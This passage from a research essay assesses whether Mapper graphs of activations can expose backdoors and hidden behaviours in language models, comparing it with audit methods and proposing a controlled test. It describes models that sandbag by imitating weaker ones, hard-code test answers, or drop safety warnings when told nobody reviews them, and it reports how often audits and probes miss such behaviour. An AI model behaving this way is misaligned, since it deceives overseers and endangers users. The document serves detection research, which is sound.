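A difference that a linear classifier can find may be too small for clustering to detect. Suppose two groups each have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and their averages differ by 4 in one of those directions. A linear classifier would label about 98% of points correctly. But the average squared distance between two points is 8,192 within a group and 8,208 between groups, a difference of 0.2%, so clustering by distance would not separate them. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which makes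 the problem less severe. A lens along the right direction would help, but finding that direction normally requires labels.

Fay and colleagues also password-locked two models and compared their activations with and without the password. For Mistral 7B, the classifier was again perfect, but the direction of the main difference changed between layers. Having the password in the prompt could also change the activations by itself, apart from unlocking the model. Testing prompts with a wrong password of similar length would show how much of the difference comes from unlocking.

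In another test, the team used attacks designed to evade a detector based on activations. The attack inputs had four loops, compared with 12 for clean inputs. However, the attack data also had fewer pieces, 50 compared with 64. Every distinct point starts as its own piece, so the attack set was apparently smaller, and smaller sets tend to have fewer loops.

### Recognising what the group has in common

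Chen and colleagues made poisoned clusters easy to check by showing the analyst a mosaic of the images in each one. For example, an analyst can recognise poisoning from a mosaic of stop signs with stickers, all labelled as speed limits.

Language models can also misbehave in ways that are much harder to see. Kane and colleagues trained a model to leave out warnings about obvious dangers whenever the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) indicated that nobody would review its answers. An analyst reading a node of these conversations would see ordinary, helpful answers without the warnings. The only clue might be the phrase shared by the system prompts, which could look like a harmless detail of the software's setup.

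Taylor and colleagues made sandbagging equally hard to recognise by training a model called Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so that Cedar's wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Colouring a graph by error would therefore show where Cedar did badly, but not that it could have done better.

Harmless oddities could also be mistaken for hidden behaviours. Taylor and colleagues gave some of their models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which didn't affect their scores. These habits triggered false alarms in linear probes trained to detect deception from activations. A Mapper graph could just as easily put outputs showing these habits in a component of their own.

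The AuditBench results suggest that even a description in words may not be enough to reveal a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, the sparse autoencoder features active in each target model. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A Mapper node offers less help because it is only a list of inputs, with no description of what they share.

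### How often audits find planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which four teams examined a model trained to exploit a grader's biases and hide that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that helped.

Results since then have been weaker. Taylor and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the team had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it got two right.

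Training on one correct worked example would have restored the performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time before trying it on the tasks where Oak underperformed. This training also sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

AuditBench has the most systematic figures. Its investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The models they examined had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food.

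| Audit | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | Chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| | Generated text completions | 58.0% of runs |
| | Generated user turns | 53.2% of runs |
| | Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% of runs |
| Szablewski and colleagues, quirks trained in directly | Activation oracles | 41.1% of answers |
| Szablewski and colleagues, quirks copied from another model's outputs | Activation oracles | 16.3% of answers |

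The best tools in AuditBench worked from the models' outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one group of models with the bias against AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained with documents describing the behaviour and then lightly trained not to confess, tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confession was stronger, the same tools lowered average success by about 4 percentage points.

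Szablewski and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they matched how often the models showed each quirk. Oracles did better when they could compare the model with its original version, which an auditor may not have. The researchers found little useful signal from sparse autoencoders.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change them. Access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words did not improve the predictions. That last tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A Mapper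 node also doesn't show what causes the model's response, only which inputs resemble one another.

### What Mapper could add

Mapper's main attraction is that the analyst doesn't need labels or prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Most alternatives require more. Kane and colleagues' method, for example, fine-tunes a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and checks whether the model learns it unusually fast.

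In a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely says that it has run code, training 5% of the weights in the fine-tuning add-on produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was 0% for two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have. The test needs no trigger, but someone must first suspect the behaviour. A graph could in principle help them decide what to suspect, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that step harder than checking a suspicion.

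The main objection is that a behaviour absent from the sample leaves no group in the graph, whatever the settings. Chen and colleagues define a successful backdoor as one that doesn't change the model's answers to inputs without the trigger, so those answers don't reveal the backdoor either.

Fine-tuning can leave traces on unrelated inputs, but Mapper is poorly suited to finding them. Szablewski and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who averaged the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Amplifying that difference often revealed the planted behaviour.

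If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the Euclidean distances between activations stay the same. A principal-component lens shifts by a constant, and the Mapper graph doesn't change. Matching the graphs of the original and fine-tuned models, as TopoAlign does, would therefore not reveal the shift. In practice the shift varies somewhat between inputs, but subtracting one model's average activation from the other's is a much more direct way to find it.

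### A fair test

A fair test would plant triggers in several language models and give Mapper and competing methods the same inputs and the same amount of analyst time. Each model would process 100,000 prompts, with the trigger in 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of them. The analyst would read 500 prompts with the model's responses. An analyst needs to see a few similar cases to notice a pattern, so the last column gives the chance that 500 randomly chosen prompts include at least three with the trigger.

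| Share with the trigger | Triggered prompts | Expected among 500 random ones | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0015% |

If a hidden behaviour appears in 1% of prompts, reading a random sample would usually be enough to find it, so lower rates are a better test of Mapper. A group of ten prompts is close to the smallest that most versions of Mapper can show, and slicing the data could split even that group.

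Each method would choose its 500 prompts by a rule fixed in advance:

- **Mapper:** ten prompts from each of 50 nodes or components, starting with the smallest that contain at least five distinct prompts.
- **Clustering:** the same rule applied to HDBSCAN clusters of all the vectors, without slices or edges.
- **Outlier scores:** the prompts farthest from their 20th, 200th and 2,000th nearest neighbours (one distance for each group size), with a third of the places for each.
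- **Sparse autoencoder features:** the ten strongest examples of each of the 50 rarest features that are active on at least five prompts.
- **Random choice:** 500 prompts drawn at random.

The researchers would set the layer, distance, lens and cover on separate practice models with different triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models and included those 12 in the final results. A stricter test would leave the development models out of the results. The analyst shouldn't know the trigger, which method chose the prompts, or whether the model has a hidden behaviour.

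Half the models should therefore be controls without a hidden behaviour. As in Taylor and colleagues' game, some should have harmless distractions, such as a strange phrase that appears as often as the trigger but doesn't affect the responses. Otherwise an analyst could score well by reporting anything odd.

The triggers should include both meaningless strings and ordinary situations, such as a system prompt saying that nobody will review the answer. A meaningless string may form its own group just because the text is unusual. Building the same graph from the original model, before anyone planted the behaviour, would test for this. If the triggered prompts form a group there too, the group reflects the unusual text, and clustering the prompts themselves might have found it with less computation.

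The researchers should also plant each behaviour in several ways, including by training a model on another model's outputs, because Szablewski and colleagues found that behaviours planted this way were much harder to detect.

To succeed, the analyst would have to name both the trigger and the behaviour, then confirm them by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues provide a suitable procedure. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points. The analyst could add the suspected trigger to new prompts and apply the same threshold.

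The test needs enough models to distinguish Mapper from plain clustering. If Mapper succeeded on six models where clustering failed, and clustering never succeeded where Mapper failed, a sign test would give p = 0.03. With five such models, p would be 0.06. A dozen models with planted behaviours is therefore about the minimum, and would be enough to detect only a large advantage. A language model can audit the same model repeatedly without remembering the answer, which a person can't do. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their audits this way, running their investigator 16 times per model and tool.
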